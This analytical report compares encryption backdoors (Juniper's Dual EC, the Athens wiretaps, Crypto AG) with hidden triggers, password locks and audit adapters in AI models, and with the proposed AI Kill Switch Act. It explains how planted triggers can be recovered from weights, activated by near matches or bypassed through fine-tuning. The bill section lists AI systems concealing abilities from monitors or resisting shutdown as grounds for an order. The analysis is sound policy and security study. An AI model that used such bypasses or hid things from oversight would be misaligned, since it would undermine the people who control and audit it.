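On 24 January 2005, the intruders made an update that stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate the failures. Each exchange regularly saved a copy of its memory, and Ericsson found the hidden software in those copies. Ericsson told Vodafone on 4 March, and four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove the software.

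Prevelakis and Spinellis think Vodafone almost certainly alerted the culprits by disabling the software on 7 March, before investigators could trace the phones. But according to their timeline, the phones made no more calls from 4 March onward. A leak from somebody who knew about Ericsson's findings would explain why the calls stopped at least as well, though the timing could also be chance.

Much of the other evidence disappeared. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days to leave room for billing data. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone wiped access logs in an upgrade and destroyed an exchange's visitor books on schedule. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their account in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible or whether insiders had helped. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former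 CIA officer in 2015.

Buying the missing management program might not have exposed the intrusion. The hidden software never entered its numbers in the exchange's official list, so an auditor comparing that list with the program's could have found nothing wrong. Ericsson found the software because it examined a record that the intruders had not managed to falsify. Nobody had checked that record before, although it had been available for months.

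Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that two security researchers drew slightly different lessons from the case. Matt Blaze, who found the flaw in Clipper, saw it as evidence that built-in interception attracts abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure. Bellovin's emphasis seems right for this case, since better records might have exposed the taps much sooner and would have given investigators a chance to identify who was behind them.

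### How the Juniper firewalls changed hands

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls encrypted traffic between a customer's offices. To create encryption keys, a firewall needs numbers that outsiders can't predict. From 2008, NetScreen used a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and promoted as a federal standard.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the number. The generator keeps a secret number, s. If x(…) means the first coordinate of a point, then each round works like this:

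- output = x(sQ), with a small part removed
- next secret number = x(sP)

Now suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can take an output, recover the point sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so someone who knows d can predict everything the generator produces from then on. NetScreen's output left out only 2 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, leaving 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. The output looks random to anyone who doesn't know d.

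The number d therefore works like an escrow key, and whoever chooses Q can arrange to know it. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. Juniper used its own Q instead of the one in the federal standard, but Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues note in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that Juniper has never explained how it generated that value. Nobody outside can tell whether anyone knew the original d.

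Juniper also said that a second generator scrambled Dual EC's output before the firewall used it. Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running in the default configuration. A laboratory that certified the product had missed the error.

Bloomberg News' *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear* (2021) helps explain why a company would choose such a generator. It reports that the US Department of Defense made Dual EC a condition of certain contracts, and that Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor when they added it. The department declined to discuss this. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden later supported the suspicion that the NSA had built in the weakness deliberately.

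In 2012, intruders got into Juniper's systems and replaced Q with a value of their own. They also changed the expected answer in the software's self-test, so the test still passed. Juniper distributed the altered software to its customers for more than three years. Bloomberg News reports that Juniper's investigators blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper itself has blamed only an unnamed state. The US government had not published an assessment when CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* appeared.

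Juniper had noticed the 2012 break-in but mistook it for an attempt to steal trade secrets. It announced the altered code in December 2015, after an internal review. By 2021, no victim other than Juniper had come forward, but this offers little reassurance because, as Juniper warned, customers could not tell whether anyone had intercepted and decrypted their traffic.

Keeping the original d perfectly secret would not have prevented any of this, because the intruders replaced Q and did not need the original d. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q, which shut out the intruders but not anyone who might have known the original d. Juniper promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

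A Juniper lawyer told Congress in 2020 that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. Matthew Green, one of the researchers who analysed the firewalls, called this technically true, since the hackers did not use Dual EC to break in. But once inside, they only had to change a few constants. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding a comparable mechanism from scratch would have required far more invasive changes, which someone would have been more likely to notice.

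This argument is good but not conclusive. Somebody also inserted a master password into the same software, and Juniper took more than two and a half years to find that too. An intruder who could edit Juniper's code evidently didn't need Dual EC to plant a backdoor. But the password was cruder, because each use left a small record unless the hacker deleted it, whereas someone decrypting intercepted traffic never had to touch the firewall.

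### Access to the list of targets

Intruders may want to know who is being wiretapped even if they can't listen to the calls. In January 2010, Google announced that hackers had broken into its systems and said their main aim was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. Three years later, the Washington Post reported that they had also sought information about surveillance targets. Current and former US officials said the hackers had reached a database with years of such information (The Japan Times, 2013). According to Wired (2013), the database included classified orders from foreign intelligence investigations.

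Such a database would be valuable to a foreign government, which could warn any of its agents on the list or feed false information to whoever is listening. But the story comes from unnamed officials, who did not know how much the hackers had learned. It is also not public how long the hackers had access to the database or which precaution would have stopped them, so the case is poor evidence about particular controls.

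The intrusions by the group known as Salt Typhoon are better documented. They became public in September 2024, and US officials attribute them to China. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) counts at least eight US communications companies among the victims. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994 while the government was still promoting Clipper, requires telephone companies to be able to tap calls for the police.

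Campaigners often cite Salt Typhoon as proof that hackers will come in through the police's door. The official statements support a weaker claim. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that the hackers had:

- stolen customers' call records
- compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics
- copied certain information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement

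The agencies did not say that the hackers had operated the wiretap systems or entered through them. But Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the group breached several companies' "lawful intercept" systems, which hold wiretap requests. The FCC, which regulates US telecommunications, found that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses to get into the networks. On this evidence, the hackers reached the wiretap systems after entering the networks by other means.

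The wiretap systems may not have been the hackers' main target. According to Fortune (2024), officials came to think that the hackers wanted broad access to the telephone system. The built-in access explains only part of the damage, because companies keep call records for billing, and hackers could have stolen those even if CALEA had never existed.

Under CALEA, a phone company may activate a tap only with a court order or other lawful authority, and one of its own employees has to take part. This safeguard restricts who can start a wiretap, but it doesn't stop a hacker from copying a database of existing ones. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that the law also required companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception, and suggested that they were unlikely to manage this without basic measures such as changing default passwords. That November, under new leadership, the FCC withdrew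 the ruling, calling it unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to improvements that companies had agreed to make voluntarily.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found major structural weaknesses in US telephone networks. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden believes that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon intrusions by requiring better security. He may be right, but two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old signalling system that was one of the weaknesses in the report, although one of them said the group had used it for early reconnaissance.

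Police agencies can lose this information as well. In 2026, the FBI classed a breach of the networks it uses to manage wiretaps as a "major incident". Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that the affected system held surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. CPO Magazine's *FBI Surveillance System Security Breach Declared a Major Cyber Incident* attributes the breach to suspected Chinese hackers. Better security at the phone companies would not protect the FBI's copy.

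### When the intended holders are the problem

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF drew on internal intelligence histories to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies arranged for many of its machines to use ciphers the agencies could break. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

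The CIA and its partner kept the weakness in Crypto AG's machines largely secret, and no hostile power is known to have taken over the access in nearly five decades. The case is the best evidence against Jennifer Granick's broad claim that no backdoor exists that only the US government can exploit, which she made to Bloomberg News while at the American Civil Liberties Union. But a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993 and had used the weak ciphers to gather its own intelligence. The Soviet Union and China, perhaps the most valuable targets, never bought the machines.

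The customers paid for security but got insecure ciphers. Most of the company's employees did not know this either, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months on suspicion of spying. Stronger protection for the agencies' secret would have prolonged the deception. The customers lacked a seller they could trust and an independent way to check the ciphers.

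The target of a police wiretap doesn't know about it, but the public knows that wiretaps exist, which laws govern them and roughly how many of them courts authorise each year. Crypto AG's customers, by contrast, didn't know that the access existed, so they couldn't consent to it or argue for limits.

Access can also be misused by insiders, who hold it legitimately but use it for an illegitimate purpose. In 2017, Brooklyn prosecutor Tara Lenich pleaded guilty to illegal wiretapping. For more than a year, she had forged judges' signatures on orders to tap the phones of a police detective and a fellow prosecutor. A phone company's check for a court order offers little protection against an official who can forge one convincingly.

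The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the Athens case was outside theft or insider misuse. If the NSA knew Juniper's original d, the Dual EC case began like Crypto AG, with the intended holder able to read traffic without the customers' knowledge, and became outside theft when the intruders changed Q.

### How often does built-in access fail?

These cases can't answer that, because they are well known precisely because something went wrong. Suppose there are N systems with built-in access, k of them have publicly known abuse, and a share q of all abused systems ever becomes public. A rough estimate of the share that has been abused is:

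k / (qN)

With five known cases among 1,000 systems, the rate of abuse would be 0.5% if every abuse came to light, but 10% if only one in twenty did. Nobody has good figures for the number of systems or the share of abuses that come to light. The known cases give some reason to think that share is low. An accident exposed the Athens wiretaps, and Juniper's customers could not have detected the change to Dual EC by testing their firewalls.

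Some access systems appear to have worked. US courts authorise thousands of wiretaps a year, and phone companies have supported such taps under CALEA for decades. Publicly known cases of outsiders using these systems to listen to calls are rare, and even the official account of Salt Typhoon doesn't establish that it was one. This is reasonable evidence that a widely used access system can operate for years without frequent, obvious disaster, but much weaker evidence that nobody has secretly abused one.

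Clipper offers less support because, although no theft of its escrowed keys is publicly known, so few people bought the devices that a thief would have had little to gain. Crypto AG kept its secret from most of its customers for decades, but a critic of hidden access would not count that as a system working properly.

The benefits are also hard to measure. According to a 2020 Claims Journal report, supporters of the NSA's backdoors say they have helped collect vital intelligence abroad, including terrorists' messages. Agencies have good reason to keep such successes secret, so the public record probably understates both the successes and the abuses.

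Failures don't always leave a record that outsiders can learn from. According to a spokesman for Senator Wyden, the NSA told the senator's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on Juniper, but later said it could not find the document.

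## Which encryption arguments carry over to AI models, and which do not?

The warning that keys attract thieves carries over well to AI models, especially to elicitation keys, because a thief could release abilities that the developer meant to withhold. The argument that keys cannot be stored safely because police need them quickly mostly fails for audit keys, since an auditor can usually arrange an audit weeks ahead. AI models also add a problem that escrow did not have, because people can sometimes activate or bypass a trained trigger without knowing the key.

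| Objection to exceptional access | Audit key | Elicitation key | Defensive trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys attract thieves | Weak if the key is a separate component | Strong | Partly applies |
| Fast access rules out safe storage | Fails for scheduled audits | Applies | Applies |
| Complexity creates flaws | Partly applies | Applies | Applies |
| A stolen key exposes old messages | Only if someone kept the conversations | Fails, but future use is at risk | Fails, but future use is at risk |
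| Users lose privacy | Only if the audit covers real conversations | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Several governments want access | Partly applies | Strong | Partly applies |

### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have compared controls on AI with the fight over encryption. In *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, Galligan discusses a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Galligan argues that a version of Claude without these limits would resemble an encryption backdoor, because others could steal it, copy it or demand one of their own.

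Galligan acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. With encryption, a person either has the key or doesn't, while users can get around a model's limits with prompts or remove them with further training. Galligan thinks this makes exceptions more dangerous, because limits that are already weak will erode faster once governments start asking for exemptions. That political prediction could be right, but the claim that an exception belongs to everyone who can find it is too strong for a hosted model. An outsider who knows that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 still has to get past Anthropic's vetting or steal the weights to use it.

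NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* draws a similar lesson about hardware, citing Clipper as a reason not to build remote off-switches into AI chips. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, and its account of Clipper is slightly inaccurate. It says Clipper's flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the software, whereas the flaw Blaze found let users escape the escrow. Still, NVIDIA's opponents accept the basic lesson. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* defends a bill that would make companies verify where advanced chips are, but agrees that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches.

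*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions Clipper in discussing misuse by governments. It warns that people could exploit a reporting mechanism to obtain sensitive information, or an enforcement mechanism to disrupt legitimate work. The warning applies to audit keys, which are a kind of reporting mechanism, and to defensive triggers, which are a kind of enforcement mechanism.

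None of these comparisons is mainly about audit keys. Galligan's argument applies poorly to audit keys, which make a model report on itself but don't lift its limits. Galligan even recommends audited use, with permanent logs and independent review, as an alternative to a special version.

### What a thief would gain

An escrow database was a tempting target because one theft could expose many people. In 1998, Abelson and colleagues described a recovery centre with one key for everything as the worst arrangement, calling it a "single point of failure". An access lock like *SudoLM*'s has the same weakness because every authorised user shares one password. If that password leaked, anyone who can send the model a message could use the restricted abilities.

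Giving each user a separate key in an escrow system limits the damage if one key is compromised, but it makes the system more complex. Separate keys may help less in a model, because fine-tuning that unlocks one ability can unlock others too.

The harm from a theft also differs. A stolen escrow key lets the thief read what people have already said, while a stolen elicitation key gives the thief a new capability. An elicitation key would be worth stealing if it unlocked detailed help with dangerous biology, but hardly so if it only unlocked a premium writing style.

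A developer could reply that a password adds little risk because the weights are more valuable to a thief and must be guarded anyway. Anyone who steals the weights can often recover a locked ability by fine-tuning, and some evidence suggests that a thief might need neither fine-tuning nor the password. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes small language models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue an English text in French or German. By changing certain patterns in the models' internal activity, the researchers could sometimes make them switch languages without the trigger.

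This reply holds for a thief who can break into a data centre, but it is much less convincing for ordinary leaks. Any authorised customer could pass on a password in a text message, whereas a large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

A thief would get less from an audit key in a separate adapter, which is useless without access to the running model. With that access, the thief could learn about the model's hidden faults and perhaps exploit them. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that people could also use such a technique to extract information a model withholds for safety reasons, which would turn the audit key into an elicitation key. They reply that ordinary customers of a hosted model lack the necessary access, and that anyone who has it could do worse things anyway. This is reassuring about customers, but not about a dishonest auditor, who would have that access as part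 of the job.

For defensive triggers, a comparison from *Keys under doormats* is more useful than the escrow examples. Abelson and colleagues likened guaranteed police access to requiring that every aircraft be controllable from the ground. Such a system might help in a hijacking, but it would be very complex and risky. Like ground control of an aircraft, a defensive trigger changes what a system does, so whoever controls it can interfere with other people's use.

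A trigger that only causes refusals limits the damage, because a chatbot that refuses to answer is usually a nuisance. A refusal could be more serious if the model is halfway through a task in a hospital or a bank. Strangers have already used one such trigger, Anthropic's public refusal string, for their own purposes.

### What the developer can already do

Key escrow created a new power, because it gave access to messages that even the company carrying them could not read.

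A developer can already question its model, inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it, so holding an audit key gives it convenience but little additional power. The key does give an outside auditor new power, but the auditor is inspecting a company's product rather than a private person's letters.

This argument is weaker for triggers that change how a model treats its users. A developer could make a model more restrictive or more permissive by retraining it, but the change would affect every user, and some would notice. A developer who controls the weights can instead build in a secret trigger, which lets its holder discriminate quietly by changing the model's behaviour only for chosen people.

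### Does an audit have to be fast?

US rules in the 1990s would have required key holders to answer requests within two hours at any time of day. Abelson and colleagues argued that this deadline ruled out keeping keys in a bank vault and might leave clerks too little time to check requests they had doubts about. They also argued that meeting it would usually require a network linking key holders to a great many police agencies, which would be extraordinarily hard to secure.

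Audits before a model's release have no such deadline. The developer knows roughly when the model will be ready, so the auditor can book a date, and the holders of a split key can bring their parts to a secure room. Suppose a key has five holders and any three of them can use it. If each has an independent 50% chance of being available within two hours, they will fail to assemble the key in half of their attempts. If each has a 99% chance of being available within a week, they will fail about once in 100,000 attempts.

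Splitting the key also protects against theft. If each part has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, a thief has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting at least three, compared with 1 in 100 for a key kept in one piece. The extra time makes it practical to split custody this way.

One reason the 1998 report gives for doubting split keys is that fast access would need fast systems for combining the parts, and both those systems and the complete key would be new weak points. With a week's notice of an audit, the holders can instead combine the parts on a computer with no network connection. An audit adapter is still exposed during use, because it has to run alongside the model, usually on the developer's computers, where the developer could copy it. The auditor can limit the damage by training a new adapter for the next audit.

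Abelson and colleagues doubted that many secure escrow systems could work on the required scale, even with a day to respond to each request. But that scale included millions of users and thousands of police agencies, while an AI developer might deal with a handful of auditors who know its staff by name. Their 1998 report noted that small organisations can check requests in ways that don't work for strangers. For example, a supervisor knows who is entitled to which key and can judge whether a request makes sense.

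The argument about speed still applies in some situations. If an AI agent is causing damage, an investigator may want to question the model within hours. A company might also want its model's honest persona to review every answer, so the adapter would have to stay loaded all the time and couldn't be kept in a safe. Governments can also demand quick action. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before sharing two of its models with foreign nationals. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. That order had nothing to do with an audit key, but it shows how little time an official might allow.

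Elicitation keys and defensive triggers have to be available on demand, whereas audits can proceed more slowly. Customers with special access expect it to work whenever they need it. The defensive trigger in *BackdoorAlign* protects the model only if the operator adds it to every request, so the secret has to be stored on the computers that serve the public. Split custody could protect a backup copy of the secret, but not the copy in daily use.

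### Complexity and second purposes

Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA tested telephone switches with built-in wiretapping and found security problems in every one submitted. Adding access to a complicated system had evidently created faults that the manufacturers missed.

Hidden mechanisms in models have a similar problem, since they can interfere with each other and sometimes activate without their trigger. If an elicitation key activates by accident, the model releases something restricted, while an accidental defensive trigger causes an unnecessary refusal. An unreliable audit key can make a harmless model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe.

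The best reply is that one developer with one model has a much smaller job than the hundreds of thousands of developers who would have had to add exceptional access to their products. The developer can also test its mechanisms more openly than anyone could test secret police access. Researchers can try an audit key on models with known faults, as Dietz and colleagues did. The developer loses this second advantage if it keeps the whole mechanism secret.

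Testing can only sample a model's behaviour, though, so a mechanism could have a second purpose that the tests miss. Researchers have built an example that connects the encryption debate directly with hidden functions in trained models. It concerns client-side scanning, a proposal for detecting illegal images on encrypted messaging services by checking them on the sender's phone before encryption. The phone runs a neural network that turns an image X into a list of numbers, H(X). It compares this with the list d for each known illegal image and reports X if:

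distance between H(X) and d < T

where T is a threshold that the system's designer sets.

In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a perceptual hashing network to detect copies of illegal images and also to recognise one chosen person's face. It identified that person 67% of the time, and the second task did not make it worse at detecting copies. If each photo of that person had an independent 67% chance of triggering a report, someone who sent three would have a 96% chance of triggering at least one.

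The operator turns on the second function by adding one illegal-looking image to the database. Jain and colleagues chose this method because outside organisations might inspect the database and would find only the kind of image they expected. The network also does not react to faces in general, so an inspector who tried it on photos of other people would probably notice nothing unusual.

The same thing could happen with an audit component. A developer that accepts an adapter from an auditor can't be sure the adapter only performs audits, and an auditor that accepts one from the developer has the opposite worry. The risk is easier to contain than it would be on billions of phones, because both sides can run the adapter on an isolated computer and restrict who sees its output.

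### Can anyone retire a key?

Escrow rules out forward secrecy because the holder can't destroy old keys. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1998 that over the years a holder might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor.

Forward secrecy has no exact equivalent in AI models, because a trigger doesn't decrypt anything. A stolen escrow key can expose past messages, whereas a leaked trigger lets people use the hidden behaviour from then on, until someone replaces the model or disables the trigger. The closest counterpart to forward secrecy is therefore the ability to disable a trigger quickly and completely, preferably without retraining the model.

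The holder of a separate audit adapter can delete it and train another without changing the model's normal answers. The holder may face some pressure to keep old adapters, since a court might want to know years later why a model gave certain advice. The holder would then have to keep each old adapter together with the old model weights, much as an escrow agent has to keep old keys. But a stolen adapter would not decrypt old conversations, so the thief would need to get readable copies from somewhere else.

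A trigger in the weights is much harder to retire. Training the model to recognise a new trigger doesn't remove the old one, and backdoors sometimes survive attempts to train them away. Li and colleagues list this as an open problem. They want triggers that survive accidental changes but that a developer can remove on purpose under an agreed procedure. But whatever helps a trigger survive routine updates may also make it harder to delete.

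*LLM Forensics* found that blocking certain internal patterns while the model ran could suppress the switch to French or German, so a provider might one day be able to disable a trigger without retraining. It also found that the patterns that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so a provider that blocked the wrong ones might believe it had retired a trigger that still worked. These are early results, from a simple backdoor in models with only 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

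### Whose secrets does an audit expose?

The strongest moral objection to exceptional access is that it exposes people's private messages. An audit key doesn't have to do this, because the honest persona can list hidden preferences in an empty conversation with no user involved, and an auditor can also invent test conversations. Both methods expose the developer's secrets instead.

However, the auditor may eventually want real conversations. Some models behave differently when they suspect a test, and rare misconduct may never appear in a few thousand invented exchanges. If the auditor starts reading what customers wrote, the privacy objection applies again. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and a staff member with access could misuse this information. Abelson and colleagues cite a telephone surveillance case in which insiders at Telecom Italia appear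 to have enabled wiretaps on 6,000 people, including judges and journalists, between 1996 and 2006.

The auditor could also use the same key to examine users. Dietz and colleagues trained their persona on 11 topics, two of which were malicious user queries and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Because the review instruction determines what the persona looks for, a government with access to the adapter and the stored conversations could change it to ask which users seemed to hold certain opinions.

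A developer could reply that most hosted chatbots are not end-to-end encrypted and that its staff can already read conversations under some conditions. Access by the developer therefore reduces privacy less than key escrow does, but giving an outside auditor access would let another party read the conversations.

The difference shrinks further when an AI assistant works inside an encrypted messaging app. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes this as the possible start of "Crypto Wars 3.0" and warns that if an assistant can read encrypted messages for a good purpose, others could use the same access to track people. An audit that replayed the assistant's conversations would give the auditor messages that the app had promised to keep private, so the original objection to exceptional access would apply almost unchanged.

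### Finding a key by accident

With good encryption, a nearly correct guess at the key reveals nothing. Clipper's 80-bit unit keys had about 10^24 possible values. At 100 million guesses a day, trying them all would take around 30 trillion years.

Trained triggers are far less exact than encryption keys. In some of the models that Microsoft tested, one token from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words different from those used in training also produced harmful answers, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. These experiments used malicious backdoors, but if an elicitation key behaved the same way, other inputs could also activate the hidden behavior, including some that its developer didn't know about.

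Let q be the chance that an ordinary message happens to contain something close enough to a trigger, and let M be the number of messages per day. The expected number of accidental activations per day is:

q × M

If q is one in a billion and a popular service receives 100 million messages a day, users will activate the trigger about once every ten days. Most would probably dismiss the result as a strange answer, but users share strange answers online, and a few will try to reproduce them.

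Someone with a model's files can also sometimes recover its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the research behind Microsoft's scanner, found that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor and can sometimes be made to repeat fragments of them, including the trigger.

Discovery is far from certain, though. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's first step, on one model, but it suggests that success with fixed phrases may not extend to broader triggers.

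These findings make it difficult to apply Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should remain secure when everything except the key is public. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that the debate about openness in AI has useful parallels with the older one in computer security, including the value of outside contributions and public trust. A developer can follow Kerckhoffs's rule by publishing how its mechanism works. But if it also publishes the weights, people may be able to recover the key, because the weights contain the pattern that recognises it. Cryptographers have shown that some models could in theory hide a backdoor much better than this, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that level of concealment.

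The AI case is most clearly worse than escrow because a user might trigger the hidden access mechanism by accident, just by entering certain words. Clipper's critics worried about stolen keys and a faulty check value, but they didn't worry that a caller might unlock a conversation by saying the wrong word.

### Which countries get access?

The problem of competing governments is easier to manage with audits than with keys. Several countries could accept the findings of one audit, or send observers to it, without each holding a key. They might still suspect an auditor from a rival country of hiding bad results or stealing trade secrets.

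An elicitation key is more likely to cause conflict, because the abilities it unlocks are valuable. If one government can unlock a model's full skill at finding software flaws, its allies will ask for the same access and its rivals will try to steal the key. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which compares controls on advanced AI with the encryption disputes of the 1990s, argues that the credibility problem may be worse for AI because the technology belongs to private firms, which have legal duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. A foreign customer would have to trust both the firm and the government to keep their promises about access.

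A defensive trigger could cause similar distrust if foreign customers feared that another country could make their model refuse to work. Their simplest response would be to choose a model without the trigger, as foreign companies could avoid escrowed encryption in the 1990s.

### One model, two releases

Suppose a company trains a model with a password in its weights that unlocks detailed medical answers. It also has a separate audit adapter. The company first offers the model as a hosted service and later releases the weights publicly. In both cases, an authorised doctor carelessly posts the password online.

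On the hosted service, the company can log every use of the password. If 200 people an hour use it and the company notices after three days, there will have been 14,400 unauthorised uses. The company can then block the password, suspend the doctor's account and check the logs to see what people asked. Blocking one exact phrase may not be enough, since altered versions of a trigger often work. It would be better to disable the medical mode for everyone until the company has a new version of the model. The company could also have reduced the damage in advance by accepting the password only from approved doctors' accounts.

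In the open-weight release, every copy of the model contains the lock, and the company has no logs because the copies run on other people's computers. The company can publish a corrected version, but if owners replace 90% of 50,000 copies, 5,000 will still accept the password. Even that overstates the benefit, because the people who most want the restricted answers are the least likely to install the correction, and they can also make more copies.

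Somebody with the weights may not need the doctor to make a mistake. They can search for the password in private, with no limit on attempts, or fine-tune the model to bypass the lock. An elicitation key therefore provides little protection in an open-weight model.

The audit adapter is less affected because the company never put it in the released weights. An open release even helps auditing in some ways. Anyone can check that a downloaded file is identical to the one the auditor examined, while customers of a hosted service have to trust that the provider is running the audited version. Other researchers can train their own adapters and compare results. But an audit covers only the original file, and its findings may be of little use for copies that people have since altered.

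A provider can also withdraw a hosted model completely. When Anthropic received the order in June 2026, it could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, points out that a rule about some people became a worldwide shutdown. The shutdown was a crude response, but a company that had released its model's weights could not have shut the model down at all.

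Copies of a model that nobody can withdraw may cause trouble for a long time. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues noted that weaknesses deliberately introduced during the encryption disputes of the 1990s were still present in web security software, because website operators did not want to lose visitors who used old software. Those operators at least knew that newer versions existed, whereas someone who downloads an altered copy of a model from a stranger may not know which company trained it, let alone that it contains a password.

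The hosted release is safer only while the company keeps the weights to itself. Anyone who steals them has everything the open release would have provided, and the company may not find out about the theft.

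## Can governments demand, use or forbid such mechanisms?

Governments can demand some controls over AI models and can refuse to buy models they distrust, but the main AI laws of the EU and California have no rules specifically for hidden triggers. A bill before the US Congress would require the largest AI companies to keep a shutdown switch and let the government order them to use it. Much of this legislation defines misbehaviour as a model acting against its developer's wishes, so a trigger that the developer planted deliberately could fall outside these definitions.

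### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- it runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or runs a product built on one
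- it offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year. A company that only publishes weights for download might not qualify, since it provides no service, but DHS would have to consider how companies release their weights. Including such companies would achieve little, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

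Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system. DHS would have 90 days after the bill became law to write these rules. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or going back to an earlier version.

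A company can do nearly all of this without building anything into the model. The provider of a hosted model can stop the computers that run it or revoke a customer's account. Disabling a single ability comes closest to requiring a hidden access mechanism. A company could in principle train a lock into the weights, but a filter outside the model could also block the ability.

The required switch would also be public, so users could object to it, which they can't do with a trigger they have never heard of. It would still need much the same rule as a hidden trigger about who may use it and for what.

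### Who decides, what stops and on what grounds

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would decide whether to order a shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes that for now this means the Trump administration. No judge or independent body would have to approve an order in advance.

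An order could shut off anything from one account to the whole system, as long as the action was proportionate to the incident. It could cover any account that the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. This category is broad because companies write their own terms and often forbid a great deal.

As for the grounds, the sponsors' announcement, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower. DHS could give an order only after determining that one of these had already happened, outside structured testing:

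- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people died or the damage reached $100 million
- a system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

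The last ground is vague. It includes disobeying a developer or operator in a "high-stakes context", which the bill doesn't define. Suppose a hospital instructs a model to do something dangerous and the model refuses, as its developer trained it to. The model has disobeyed its operator but done what its developer intended, and the bill doesn't make clear which of the two counts.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would verify its compliance and report to Congress. An order would therefore be hard to keep secret, unlike Britain's notice to Apple.

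The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would then have five days to answer. If DHS didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company got a first answer, which would come from the same department that issued the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

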